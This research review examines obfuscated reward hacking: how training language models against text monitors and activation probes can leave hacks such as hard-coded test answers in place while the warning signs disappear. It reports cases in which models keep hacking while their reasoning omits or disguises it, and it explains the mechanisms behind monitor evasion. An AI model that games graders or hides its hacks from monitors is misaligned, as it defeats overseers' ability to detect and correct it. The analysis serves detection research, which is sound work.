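# Obfuscated reward hacking: what training against hack detectors does to a model's internal distinction between passing the grader and completing the task

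## Reward hacking, hack detectors and the difference between passing and solving

Reward hacking means earning a high reward from an automatic check while failing the task the check is meant to measure. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that score well. It now occurs regularly in large language models because developers train them on programming and mathematics problems that a computer can grade. The grader checks only what it was programmed to check, so a model that passes without solving the problem gets the same reward as one that solves it.

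A common remedy is to add a detector, which is anything that scores a model's output, reasoning or internal state for signs of hacking, and to take reward away when the score is high. The model may then stop hacking. It may also keep hacking without the detector catching it, as Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in most of their runs with simple penalties in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. This is usually called obfuscated reward hacking. The term describes a result but can seem to imply intent, so Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) prefer "circumvention" in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. The remaining question is what such training does to whatever in the model separated "this will pass" from "this is correct".

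### One task, two ways to pass

One small exercise in HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, is to return the sum of the odd values at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero. Suppose the two visible tests check that [3, 4, 5, 2] gives 8 and [2, 9, 7, 1] gives 7. A model can write a loop that visits positions 0, 2, 4 and so on and adds up the odd values there. It can also write a lookup that compares the input with those two lists and returns 8 or 7. Both programs pass the tests, but only the loop returns the right answer, 2, for [1, 1, 1].

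The grader is the automatic check that sets the training reward, here the two visible tests. R is the score it gives, from 0 to 1. The true outcome, R*, is whether the program completes the task, judged by a stricter check that training does not use, such as a long list of hidden tests. A hack is an answer with high R and low R*. The loop and the lookup both have R = 1, but R* is 1 for the loop and at or near 0 for the lookup, so only the lookup is a hack.

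*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training environment in which this definition is exact. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that holds the puzzle and the file that checks the solution. R is 1 if the checking file reports success, and R* is 1 if the expression reaches the target of the original puzzle, which can be checked exactly by arithmetic. The researchers kept R* out of training.

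Ordinary programming tasks are harder to classify because a program can be partly right. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) define both scores as the share of tests passed, from 0 to 1, and count an answer as a hack when R is at least 0.8 and R* is below 0.1. Answers with the same high R and an R* between 0.1 and 0.8 are classed separately as "narrow-honest". A loop that mishandles negative numbers would belong there if it passes the visible tests and fails some hidden ones, because the error is an honest mistake. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, show a model's attempt at this same HumanEval exercise that steps through the odd positions instead of the even ones. It would fail both visible tests above, so R is 0 and the attempt is a plain failure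 rather than a hack.

Such lookups occur in practice. *X-Coder* (2026), a project on competitive programming, reports a manual review of 700 answers from its trained model. The review found a hacking pattern in 60 answers, 56 of which hard-coded memorised sample inputs and outputs. Of the 60, 59 failed every hidden test. The other contained a correct general algorithm alongside unnecessary hard-coded samples, so hacking should not be defined by how the code looks. Appearance is also a poor guide in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, where the automated judge's instructions list hard-coded outputs as a hack but treat some pattern-matching on inputs as a possibly legitimate shortcut. Yet R and R* alone are not always enough to distinguish carelessness from cheating either. When Khalifa and colleagues moved from arithmetic to ordinary coding problems with up to three visible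 tests each, they used a second model to look for values copied from those tests.

### How training rewards a hack

Most experiments on this subject train the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each task, the model writes a group of answers and the grader scores each one. Wong and colleagues used 16 answers to each of 16 tasks per training step. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

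Suppose the model writes eight programs for the list exercise: one loop, two lookups and five that fail. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with an average of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. The loop and the two lookups each get an advantage of +1.29, and each failure gets −0.77. The update doesn't distinguish the loop from the lookups, and there are twice as many lookups to strengthen.

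Training credits the whole answer, including every intermediate step the model wrote. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a benign case in which the grader was hidden and answers where the model tested its program against the stated requirements scored higher within their group, so training reinforced the testing along with the corrected code. In the same way, a successful hack reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. Comparing answers within a group gives some protection against a bad grader because, as *X-Coder* notes, an error that shifts the scores of all answers to a task equally can partly cancel out. The errors of a hackable grader do not cancel in this way because they favour one kind of answer.

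Training against a detector changes the reward, for instance from R to R − λs, where s is the detector's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the detector flags both lookups and the penalty is half a point each, their advantage drops from 1.29 to 0.71, which is still positive. A penalty of a full point makes it negative. In both cases the score is detached, meaning it affects the model only through the reward. When the detector reads the model's internal state, developers can also attach the score, letting gradients (the calculation of how each weight in the network should change) flow through the score into that state. Training then adjusts the state directly to lower the score, in addition to any change in which answers the model writes.

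### Reading text and reading activations

The two main kinds of detector are monitors, which read text, and probes, which read the model's activations. A monitor usually reads the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. The monitor is often itself a language model instructed to look for cheating.

Activations are the numbers a network computes on its way from input to output. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in the list by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the case as a hack if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space, and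 the total measures how far the point lies along it. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples and test the probe on examples they held out.

A cruder method, which works surprisingly well, is to average the activations over the hacks and over the honest answers, then use the difference between the two averages as the direction. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, this difference-of-means direction keeps everything that differs systematically between the two sets, including length or style, so the sets need to be chosen carefully. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) looked for directions for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being tested. It used 80 pairs of non-coding sentences for each concept, with the two sentences in a pair as alike as possible in everything but the concept. Directions fitted on 60 of the pairs put all 20 of the others in the right order for all three concepts,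 though matched sentences are a much easier test than a real training run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used passages where a model hacks and passages where it declines to, and found a cosine similarity of 0.35 between the vectors for hacking and for declining (0 would mean unrelated and 1 identical). Some of what looks like a "hacking" signal is apparently also present when the model declines to hack.

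A fitted probe and a difference of means can point in different directions on the same data. For example, if hacks raise one noisy coordinate and a second coordinate contains only the same noise, the best detector subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise. The difference of means gives the second coordinate no weight, because hacks do not change it.

AUROC, the usual measure of a detector's performance, is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two hacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1, the hack scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank negative cases above positive ones, so its scores are informative but misleading if taken at face value. AUROC doesn't depend on the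 threshold above which a detector in use flags a case, so a probe whose scores have all fallen below that threshold can still have a high AUROC while flagging nothing.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well such methods read correctness in code. They tried 576 combinations of method, prompt, position, data and model, and used each resulting direction to pick the correct program out of four. On one benchmark, the best method picked correctly 71 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when they fitted the direction on tasks from that benchmark. When they fitted the direction on a different set of problems, Mistral's accuracy fell from 73.5 to 36.3 per cent. No combination was best everywhere. The models do carry a signal of correctness, but how accurately it can be read depends a good deal on the method and data used, and none of these models had been trained against a probe.

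Their labels also came from test suites, which they acknowledge are a stand-in for correctness. That is fine for most purposes, but it matters a great deal for reward hacking. In ordinary data, the programs that pass are nearly the same as the programs that are correct, so a probe fitted on them could be detecting either property. Only hacks, where R is high and R* is low, separate the two properties.

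### What it could mean for a model to have the distinction

The grader–outcome distinction is a difference inside the model between "this will pass the grader" and "this completes the task". Both are true of the loop, but only the first is true of the lookup, so a model that has the distinction should treat the two programs differently in some way. This description covers at least three claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

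A model may be able to state the difference between passing and solving when asked. Beigi and colleagues gave a model a task and a candidate solution, without test results or its earlier reasoning, and asked whether the solution was right, whether the grader would accept it, and what would explain any gap between the two. They also followed one sorting task through training and found that the model hacked the tests about a hundred steps before it stated the difference. At step 20 it sorted the list. By step 40 it was returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and its reasoning treated this as a correct solution. At step 80 it was unsure. At step 140 it wrote that this did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it anyway.

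The difference between passing and solving may be decodable from a model's activations, even if the model never states it. Beigi and colleagues built difference-of-means directions for assessing correctness, predicting what the grader accepts, and reasoning about exploits. On held-out cases, the directions reached AUROCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85, respectively. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt that asks the model about a solution, and took the labels from other models' ratings of the answer that followed. The directions therefore predict what the model is about to say about the solution. This is a real internal signal, but it doesn't measure R* directly, and the question in the prompt may have helped elicit it.

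Finally, the difference may drive what the model does. A network can represent information without using it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications, which may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. To test whether the model uses the difference, Beigi and colleagues removed the component of the activations along their three directions. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, and accuracy on coding problems without a grader barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59. But narrow-honest answers also became rarer, and ordinary failures became more common. The directions evidently affect how the model writes for a grader, but it is less clear whether they carry the choice between passing and solving in particular.

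### Five levels of monitoring and three possible answers

After training a model with a probe as part of the reward, developers may want to know what happened to the model's internal distinction between passing and solving. If the probe no longer works, that could mean several different things. Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire separate these possibilities with five levels of monitoring, each of which allows more of the original probe to change.

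| Level | What reads the trained model | What stays the same as in the original probe |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The old linear probe, reused as it is | Direction, type of probe, layer, model |
| L2 | A refitted linear probe | Type of probe, layer, model |
| L3 | A refitted nonlinear probe | Layer, model |
| L4 | A probe at a different layer | Model |
| L5 | A different model that reads the input or output | Nothing |

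A refitted probe is a new probe trained on the model's activations after training, so it needs fresh activations that someone has labelled. The step from L2 to L3 is the least intuitive. Suppose that hacks always give two coordinates the same sign and honest answers give them opposite signs. The two classes then have the same average, and no straight cut can separate them. A small nonlinear network can, because the product of the two coordinates is positive for hacks and negative for honest answers. L5 differs from the other levels because it does not rely on the first model's activations. A second model may recognise the lookup from the text of the program, as a human reviewer would, even if the first model's activations held no trace of the difference.

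With these levels the possible answers become things one can check. The distinction survives if the old probe still works (L1).

The distinction has moved if the old probe fails but another method of reading the same model's activations succeeds (L2, L3 or L4). Fel and colleagues report a clear example of this pattern, though not a case of obfuscated hacking. They trained a model on number puzzles with a forbidden file that contained the answer, and penalised it with an attached probe score. The old probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing, while refitted linear probes scored 0.97 to 0.98. The trained model had almost stopped opening the file, so they had to run both probes on stored transcripts from the original model. In another of their experiments, on harmful answers, the old probe ended at an AUROC of 0.30, while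 refitted ones reached 0.83 or more. This also counts as moving, because the old probe tended to rank harmful answers as the safer ones and so no longer worked as a detector.

The distinction disappears if no reader of the model's activations, from L1 to L4, can recover it even though the hacking continues. Fel and colleagues penalised an image classifier for relying on the background of bird photographs. Under some penalties, even a refitted nonlinear probe could not recover the background from the layer they were watching, but by then the classifier had largely stopped depending on the background, so no hidden behaviour remained. Claiming that the distinction has disappeared in a reward-hacking model requires answers that still show high R and low R*. The claim also covers every possible reader, and an experimenter can try only some of them.

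All of this tests whether the distinction can be decoded. To find out whether the trained model can still state it, we have to ask the model directly, and to find out whether it still drives the hacking, we have to intervene on the activations. A refitted probe may be a poor tool for that intervention even if it is very accurate. In the bird experiments, which held the image network fixed, penalising reliance on the difference-of-means direction brought accuracy on the hardest group of images to about 90 per cent, while penalising reliance on the direction of a probe fitted on the same balanced data brought it to about 80 per cent.

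## Why penalising a detector can remove the warning and leave the hack

Developers penalise flagged answers so that honest work earns more reward than cheating. Whether it does depends on how often honest work passes the grader and how often the detector catches the hack. A penalty can therefore stop obvious hacks and still leave a less noticeable one with the highest expected reward.

### When honesty pays

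Suppose a model can either attempt a task honestly or use an unobtrusive hack. The honest attempt passes the grader with probability q, and the detector wrongly flags it with probability f. The hack always passes, and the detector flags it with probability d. If a pass earns 1 and a flag costs λ, the honest attempt earns q − λf on average and the hack earns 1 − λd. Honesty earns more only if

λ(d − f) > 1 − q

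The left-hand side is the extra penalty for hacking. The right-hand side is how much more often the hack passes than an honest attempt, which is the reward a model gives up by being honest. If the detector flags honest attempts as often as it flags the hack, d − f is zero and no penalty is large enough to offset that advantage.

Two invented cases show how much the required penalty can vary. On a hard task, let q = 0.4, f = 0.05 and d = 0.1. The hack is more likely to pass by 0.6 and more likely to be flagged by only 0.05, so λ must exceed 0.6/0.05 = 12, which means the penalty for a flag must be more than twelve times the reward for a pass. On an easy task with q = 0.95, f = 0.05 and d = 0.3, λ only has to exceed 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

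A very large penalty can make an honest attempt score worse than a blank answer. At λ = 12, the honest attempt on the hard task earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, while a blank earns 0 (assuming the detector never flags blanks). Honest attempts on that task beat a blank only if λ is below 8 and beat the hack only if λ is above 12, so no single penalty makes honesty the best of the three choices.

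If we add an open hack that the detector catches 90 per cent of the time and set λ to 1, the average rewards are as follows.

| Choice | Hard task (q = 0.4, d = 0.1) | Easy task (q = 0.95, d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Unobtrusive hack | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Open hack | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The penalty works as intended on the easy task. On the hard task, it makes the open hack the worst choice, but the unobtrusive hack still scores well above honest work. If training moves the model from one hack to the other, the share of flagged answers drops from 90 to 10 per cent, and the model still hasn't solved anything. A developer who watched only the flags would think the penalty had succeeded.

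The number-puzzle experiment by Fel and colleagues resembles the easy case. The prompt gave an interval containing the target number, and the target was always the lowest value in it, so the model could earn full reward honestly if it noticed the pattern. Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. With a penalty based on an internal score, the model learned the honest route and solved 96 to 98 per cent of puzzles without opening the file. The probe was accurate at the start and q could rise almost to 1, so even a moderate penalty had a good chance of working.

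Training is more likely to reinforce hacks when the task is harder. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast programs for graphics processors, given a slow reference version. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference or called it from its own program. When a model cannot write a correct program, hacks are likely to be the only answers that get any reward, so training strengthens them disproportionately. The team switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which raises q. Hacking became rarer but did not stop, and the team then tightened the format checks so that the remaining hacks scored zero.

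### Why the condition can change during training

The payoff condition treats q, f and d as fixed, but training changes all three. If the model gets better at the task, q rises and the model gives up less reward by being honest. d tends to fall, because the hacks that happen to escape the detector get more reward and become more common. A developer who measures d before training measures it only on the hacks the model writes at that point, but the outcome depends on the detection rate for the least noticeable hack the model comes to write during training.

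*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a monitor can miss a hack: an information gap and elicitation error. An information gap means the monitor cannot predict from the reasoning what the model will do. Elicitation error means the monitor would misjudge the answer even if it could predict exactly what the model would do, for instance because a misleading justification distracts it. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate with current models, which are poor at hiding information in innocent-looking text. If they are right, a better monitor would raise d quite a lot.

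The condition also compares averages, but training can only strengthen answers the model actually writes. A model that never writes the unobtrusive hack will not learn it, even where it would earn more reward. Likewise, a model that never writes a correct solution cannot learn honesty from the reward, however large the penalty on hacks.

Group-relative training adds another pressure, which doesn't depend much on λ. Suppose all eight answers in a group pass by hacking, but the detector flags one. The task reward is the same for all eight, so only the flag separates them. The flagged answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whether λ is 10 or 0.01, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels λ out. Once a model hacks every time, even a tiny penalty trains it fairly hard to avoid flags, and nothing in such a group trains it to go back to honest work.

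Fel and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the penalty by the spread of task rewards within the group, relative to the spread at the start of training, with the multiplier capped at 1. If every answer in a group earns the same task reward, the spread is zero and the penalty disappears. This removes the pressure to avoid flags in groups where every answer is a hack, but it cannot move the model away from hacking once it has reached that state.

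### Two ways to lower a score

A hack is worth hiding when the payoff condition is met. The mathematics of the training update shows how training can lead to hiding, and why this can happen in two quite different places.

Let π(τ) be the probability that the model writes a text τ, and let s(τ) be the detector's score for that text. The average score is the sum of π(τ)s(τ) over all possible texts. Training lowers this average by following its gradient. Since the average is a sum of products, the gradient has two terms:

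∇E[s] = E[s(τ) ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇s(τ)]

Fel and colleagues derive a fuller version that sums scores over the tokens of a text and gives later tokens less weight, but it has the same structure. The term with ∇log π(τ), which can be called the sampling term, changes which texts the model writes. The term with ∇s(τ), the representation term, changes the score a fixed text receives by changing the activations the text produces.

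Suppose a model writes an open hack half the time and an unobtrusive hack the other half. The detector scores the open hack at 0.9 and the unobtrusive one at 0.1, so the average is 0.5. The sampling term can lower the average to 0.1 by making the model write only the unobtrusive hack. The representation term can do the same without changing what the model writes, by shifting the activations for the open hack until the detector scores it at 0.1 too. A developer can't distinguish these two changes from the average score, but can do so by running the old open hack through the trained model and scoring it again. If only the choice of text has changed, the open hack will still score 0.9.

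Detaching the score removes the representation term and leaves only the sampling term. For a text monitor, the representation term is zero either way, because the monitor is normally a separate model with its own weights, and training the model doesn't change the score the monitor gives to a particular text. The same is true of a probe that reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model.

The sampling term alone is enough to produce concealment. It makes a text less likely in proportion to its score, whatever the reason for that score. An honest loop scores low because it contains no hack, but a lookup with bland reasoning may score just as low because the monitor missed the hack. When the task reward is added, the lookup does at least as well as the loop and often better, since it always passes. The model doesn't need to plan to deceive. If it writes a range of hacks and the ones with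 more revealing reasoning lose reward, the less revealing ones will become more common.

Detaching the score doesn't completely protect the activations. The same weights produce both the text and the activations, so when training changes which texts the model writes, the activations for old texts may shift too. In the number-puzzle experiment, the old probe's balanced accuracy fell to between 0.87 and 0.90 with a detached score, compared with 0.57 with an attached one. Fel and colleagues still warn that training against a detector can teach evasion whether the score is attached or detached.

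### What happens to text monitors

Text monitors are the cleanest test of the sampling term because they don't involve the representation term. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports that Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising what a chain-of-thought monitor flags can suppress visible evidence of hacking faster than it reduces the hacking.

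That experiment used a company's internal systems, but *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, an ICML 2026 paper, reproduces the effect on open models. It uses two environments: short Python exercises from a standard set called MBPP, which the model can solve honestly, and a puzzle called Largest Island, in which hacking is the only way to earn reward. In both, after training on a combination of task reward and monitor reward, the model kept hacking while its reasoning looked harmless. Linear probes on its activations still caught most of the hacks. The puzzle is the extreme case of the payoff condition, with q at 0. Honesty then earns more than hacking only if λ(d − f) exceeds 1, and even then the model would do as well by not trying. The result on the Python exercises is more informative because the model had an honest way to earn reward.

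Anwar and colleagues tracked how hacking changed during training. They also used MBPP exercises, with two tests visible to the model and a third held back to check whether the program was general. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on some examples of hacks to make sure that it would try both hacking and solving the task. A second copy of the same model served as the monitor, which read the task and the reasoning but not the program. Hacking fell for about the first 400 of the 1,500 training steps, so a developer who stopped there would have reported that the penalty worked. Hacking then returned while the monitor's accuracy collapsed. The payoff condition predicts this pattern if d starts high and drops once the model finds reasoning that the monitor accepts.

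The failure is easy to see in the second environment, where the model answers hard mathematics questions and the grader accepts either the correct answer or any negative number. In one example, the model reasons at length about two melting snowballs, concludes that half of the smaller one remains, and then answers −50. The correct answer was one fifth, so submitting its own conclusion would have failed. The monitor reads only the reasoning and judges the attempt genuine. A negative volume is obviously absurd, so the hack would have been much easier to detect if the monitor had also read the answer. The result is therefore evidence about monitors that read only the reasoning.

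Anwar and colleagues describe what went wrong in terms of mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from knowing another. If the reasoning contains no information about the answer beyond what is in the prompt, no monitor can use it to detect a hack in the answer. They prove that reading the reasoning can improve on the accuracy of a monitor that sees only the prompt by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the presence of a hack, given the prompt. A high I makes a larger improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

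During training against the monitor on MBPP, the mutual information between reasoning and answer fell together with the monitor's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This could happen if both were just changing over time, so the researchers added a reward for reasoning that makes the model's own answer more predictable. With this reward, the model unlearned hacking on MBPP and never started hacking on the mathematics questions. The reward may work by keeping d high, because a model whose reasoning predicts its answer can't easily hack without revealing it in the reasoning. The effect was weaker in a third environment, where the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. Hacking there became less common but continued, and mutual information had little connection with the monitor's accuracy to begin with.

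To avoid judging the wording of the reasoning, Zhou and Tao based their penalty on how early a model commits to its answer. They cut the reasoning off early, had the model answer from there, and checked whether it gave the same program as it did after its full reasoning. A hard-coded answer needs no working out, so early commitment is a reasonable warning sign on these tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MBPP with two versions of the penalty, three runs each, and only the random seed differed between runs of the same version.

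All six penalised runs ended with a median score of exactly zero, compared with 1 for a run without the penalty. But 88 to 94 per cent of final answers were hacks in three of the six, and 9 to 16 per cent in the other three, so the score couldn't be used to distinguish runs that hacked heavily from runs that didn't. In many of the heavily hacking runs, the model had learned to write generic planning first, so that the hard-coded answer came after the part of the output the penalty covered. The penalty may have reduced hacking in some runs, since the rate without it was 98 per cent, but six runs are too few to be sure. Zhou and Tao also chose a training setup in which hacking is common, so these proportions shouldn't be taken as typical.

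Two other studies help narrow down the cause. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish cases where the rewards on the reasoning and the outcome are aligned, orthogonal (unrelated) or in conflict. Zhou and Tao report that conflicting rewards can preserve the unwanted behaviour while suppressing any discussion of it. For example, a penalty for mentioning the visible test answers conflicts with a grader that rewards copying them. If the grader rewarded only general solutions, the model could avoid the penalty without losing reward. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) held task accuracy constant and still found that training against a monitor made models harder to monitor. This makes it less likely that the models' reasoning changed only because they had become better or worse at the task.

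### Penalising only the answer, and transfer to new tasks

*Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* argues that applying the detector only to the final answer is not enough to keep the reasoning honest, and identifies two routes by which the penalty can spread to the reasoning.

Because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, a model that learns to make its answers look harmless may come to make all its writing look harmless. The paper calls this parametric spillover. Conditional spillover occurs because the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so training rewards that reasoning too. Both effects occur through the sampling term, even though the detector's input excludes the reasoning.

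In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to submit an answer that was stored in the script that checked it. The researchers randomised the answer, so the model could only succeed reliably by reading the script, and they penalised final outputs that mentioned the script. The trained model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned the script less often. This decline disappeared when the researchers used separate models for the reasoning and the output and also removed the part of the update that rewards reasoning for leading to harmless-looking outputs, which supports their explanation of the cause. In another environment, where the prompt contained a hint with the answer, the same two changes kept the reasoning readable but reduced the training reward almost to zero.

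In their remaining environment, the model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the penalty applied to outputs that contained the fully expanded derivative. The expanded derivative then disappeared from the reasoning as well. A reader of the work pointed out that the model might have stopped expanding the derivative, and so had nothing to hide. One of the researchers agreed that this was not an example of obfuscation. A drop in detections is evidence of concealment only if something other than the detector shows that the behaviour continues.

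Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) report that concealment can also carry over to tasks that were not in training. Zhou and Tao cite this work as showing that penalties on outputs alone can have this effect. Mitrani Hadida's team trained two small Qwen models on multiple-choice tasks where the prompt leaked information that the model was told to ignore but was rewarded for using. They left one of four tasks out of training each time and tested the model on it. On the unseen task, the models kept using the leaked information but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. The same happened with a set of medical questions.

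The transfer was only partial. In training, special tags marked the leaked information. When the researchers instead wrote it into the question as ordinary prose, the larger model's concealment carried over to choosing between programs and to questions with leaked scores, but not to agreeing with a user's false belief. Results diverged on a task with morally bad options. The published curves were also the clearest of four runs. None of the tasks required the model to reason in writing to cheat, so it could leave the hack out of its reasoning and still cheat just as well. A hack that takes several steps to work out would presumably be harder to leave out.

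### Concealment without a detector

Showing that a penalty causes concealment requires a comparison with training that has no penalty. When Anwar and colleagues made this comparison in the mathematics and Lean environments, they found that the penalty was only part of the cause. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even under the task reward alone, with the model producing reasoning that looked genuine and answers that exploited the grader. Adding the monitor to the reward reduced its accuracy further, although hacking also rose more slowly than it did without the monitor.

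The most detailed figures come from *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Meta trained four open models on hard programming problems. The reward depended on passing a flawed test system and putting the reasoning in the right format, but not on what the reasoning said. The researchers counted an answer as a confirmed hack if it contained one of three known ways of fooling the test system, passed that system, and failed a stricter one kept out of training. They then used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hack, left it out, or presented it as legitimate.

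In the main setting, the models learned about the test system beforehand from synthetic documents, and the prompt did not mention hacking. In their reasoning, two Qwen models omitted or disguised about 30 per cent of confirmed hacks, Llama-3.1-8B 99.6 per cent and Gemma-3-12B 100 per cent. Nearly all of these were omissions, and outright disguise never exceeded 1.4 per cent.

They also ran a version in which the prompt described the hacks and either asked for them, stayed neutral, forbade them, or said that only a dangerously misaligned AI would use them. The table gives the percentage of confirmed hacks acknowledged in the reasoning.

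| Model | Prompt asks for hacks | Neutral prompt | Prompt forbids hacks | Prompt calls hacks misaligned | Synthetic documents instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0 | 20.3 | 4.3 | 59.3 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 0.0 |

None of the models in this table were trained with a detector in the reward, yet their disclosure rates range from none to all. Gemma acknowledged nearly 90 per cent of its hacks when the prompt forbade them and none when it had learned about them from documents. The two Qwen models differ mainly in size, but under the neutral prompt one disclosed almost all of its hacks and the other almost none. Because rates vary this much without a detector, a low rate after training against a monitor does not by itself show that the monitor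 reduced disclosure. To show that, the rate has to be lower than the same model's rate after the same training without the monitor.

The judge may slightly overcount hidden or disguised hacks. It gave that label to 30 per cent of the Qwen 14B model's 491 hacks from the setting with synthetic documents, while a human annotator who checked 150 of them gave it to 24 per cent. The two agreed on 93 per cent of those 150. The near-total rates for Llama and Gemma come from the judge alone, though a judge with this record seems unlikely to be wrong about almost every case.

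It is less clear why the models left the hacks out. A grader that checks only the program doesn't reward an accurate description of it, and hacks of this kind are short enough to write without any working, so the reasoning can stop matching the program without affecting the reward. The models may also have been responding to disapproval. The prompts that forbade hacking reduced disclosure in all four models compared with the prompt that asked for it, and the synthetic documents also described these hacks as misaligned. Hu and colleagues never rewarded concealment, but the models had read that their developers objected to hacking.

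## The view that the model still distinguishes passing from solving

A model can stop mentioning its hacks without losing the information that helped it find them. If a penalty changes only what the model writes, its activations should still separate answers that only pass the grader from answers that complete the task, and a probe should be able to detect the difference. This is the most hopeful view of obfuscated reward hacking because developers would still have a working detector after the text monitor failed.

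### Why a hacking model might need both judgements

A hack earns extra reward only when output can pass the grader without completing the task. To exploit such cases reliably, a model has to predict what the grader will accept, and it gains from also judging whether an honest attempt would work. Suppose training mixes the easy and hard tasks from the earlier payoff table in equal numbers, with the same penalty of 1 for each flag. A model that is always honest earns 0.625 on average, one that always uses the unobtrusive hack earns 0.80, and one that solves the easy tasks and hacks the hard ones earns 0.90. The last strategy requires something in the model's activations that separates the tasks it can solve from the ones it can't, so the reward favours models that keep this information. A penalty on the model's text creates no comparable pressure to remove it, because two models that write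 the same text get the same reward whatever their activations.

This argument depends on the penalty, though. Without one, a hack that always passes earns a reward of 1 on every task, and a model that always uses it gains nothing by judging its own work. The object that compares equal to anything is one such hack. A model could learn to produce it out of habit, with no internal difference between passing and solving. Only experiments can show whether hacking models still distinguish the two.

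### Probes after a text monitor has failed

Anwar and colleagues used a reward with two parts on short Python exercises. The program earned 1 for passing the visible tests. The reasoning earned 1 if a text monitor judged it genuine and −1 if the monitor detected a hack. In total, a hack with innocent-looking reasoning earns 2, the same hack with revealing reasoning earns 0, and an honest failure earns 1. A model that can't solve the task can therefore raise its reward from 0 to 2 by changing only its reasoning.

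*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* used a similar combined reward. Its linear probes kept a high recall after the models had learned to fool the monitor. The probes read the activations at the reasoning tokens, and the monitor read the same reasoning as text, so the probes didn't succeed just because they could see the final program.

Recall is the share of hacks that a detector flags, so a probe that flags every answer has perfect recall. The published abstract doesn't report the recall, the false-alarm rate, or whether the researchers refitted the probes after training. These omissions matter most for the Largest Island puzzle, where hacking is the only way to earn reward and a well-trained model would have few honest successes to flag by mistake. The result on the Python exercises is more useful, but without the false-alarm rate it is hard to know how good the probes were.

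The paper also reports that when the models hacked, their activations during the reasoning diverged from their activations during the answer. One would expect this if the reasoning describes an ordinary solution and the answer does something else. Developers might be able to use this mismatch as a warning sign. But two passages about different things will usually produce different activations, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the model represents its answer as a hack.

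*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison. Qwen3-8B was trained on competitive programming problems, where its hacks included altering the visible tests and hard-coding outputs. The penalty came from a simple text detector that scores the final files by their words and word pairs. On the model's own passing answers, this detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 at first to 0.14 by step 240, which means it usually ranked hacks as less suspicious than honest answers. It scored 339 of 344 hacks below 0.5, and hacks were back to 46 per cent of the passing answers in training. A second detector, which read the model's activations as it wrote and was not used in the reward, flagged 96 per cent of the hacks.

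This is good evidence that activations can remain informative after a text detector fails, but weaker evidence that the model distinguishes passing from solving, because the labels mark visible shortcuts in the final files. The second detector may have responded to the act of altering a test rather than to a judgement that the task was unsolved. In a separate run, Jiang and colleagues based the penalty on 22 simple features of the files, such as how many test cases the model had removed. This detector kept an AUROC of 0.98, so hacks like these evidently leave clear traces in the code. The text detector read code rather than a chain of thought, and the new hacks mostly lacked comments, so the model may have evaded it just by leaving comments out.

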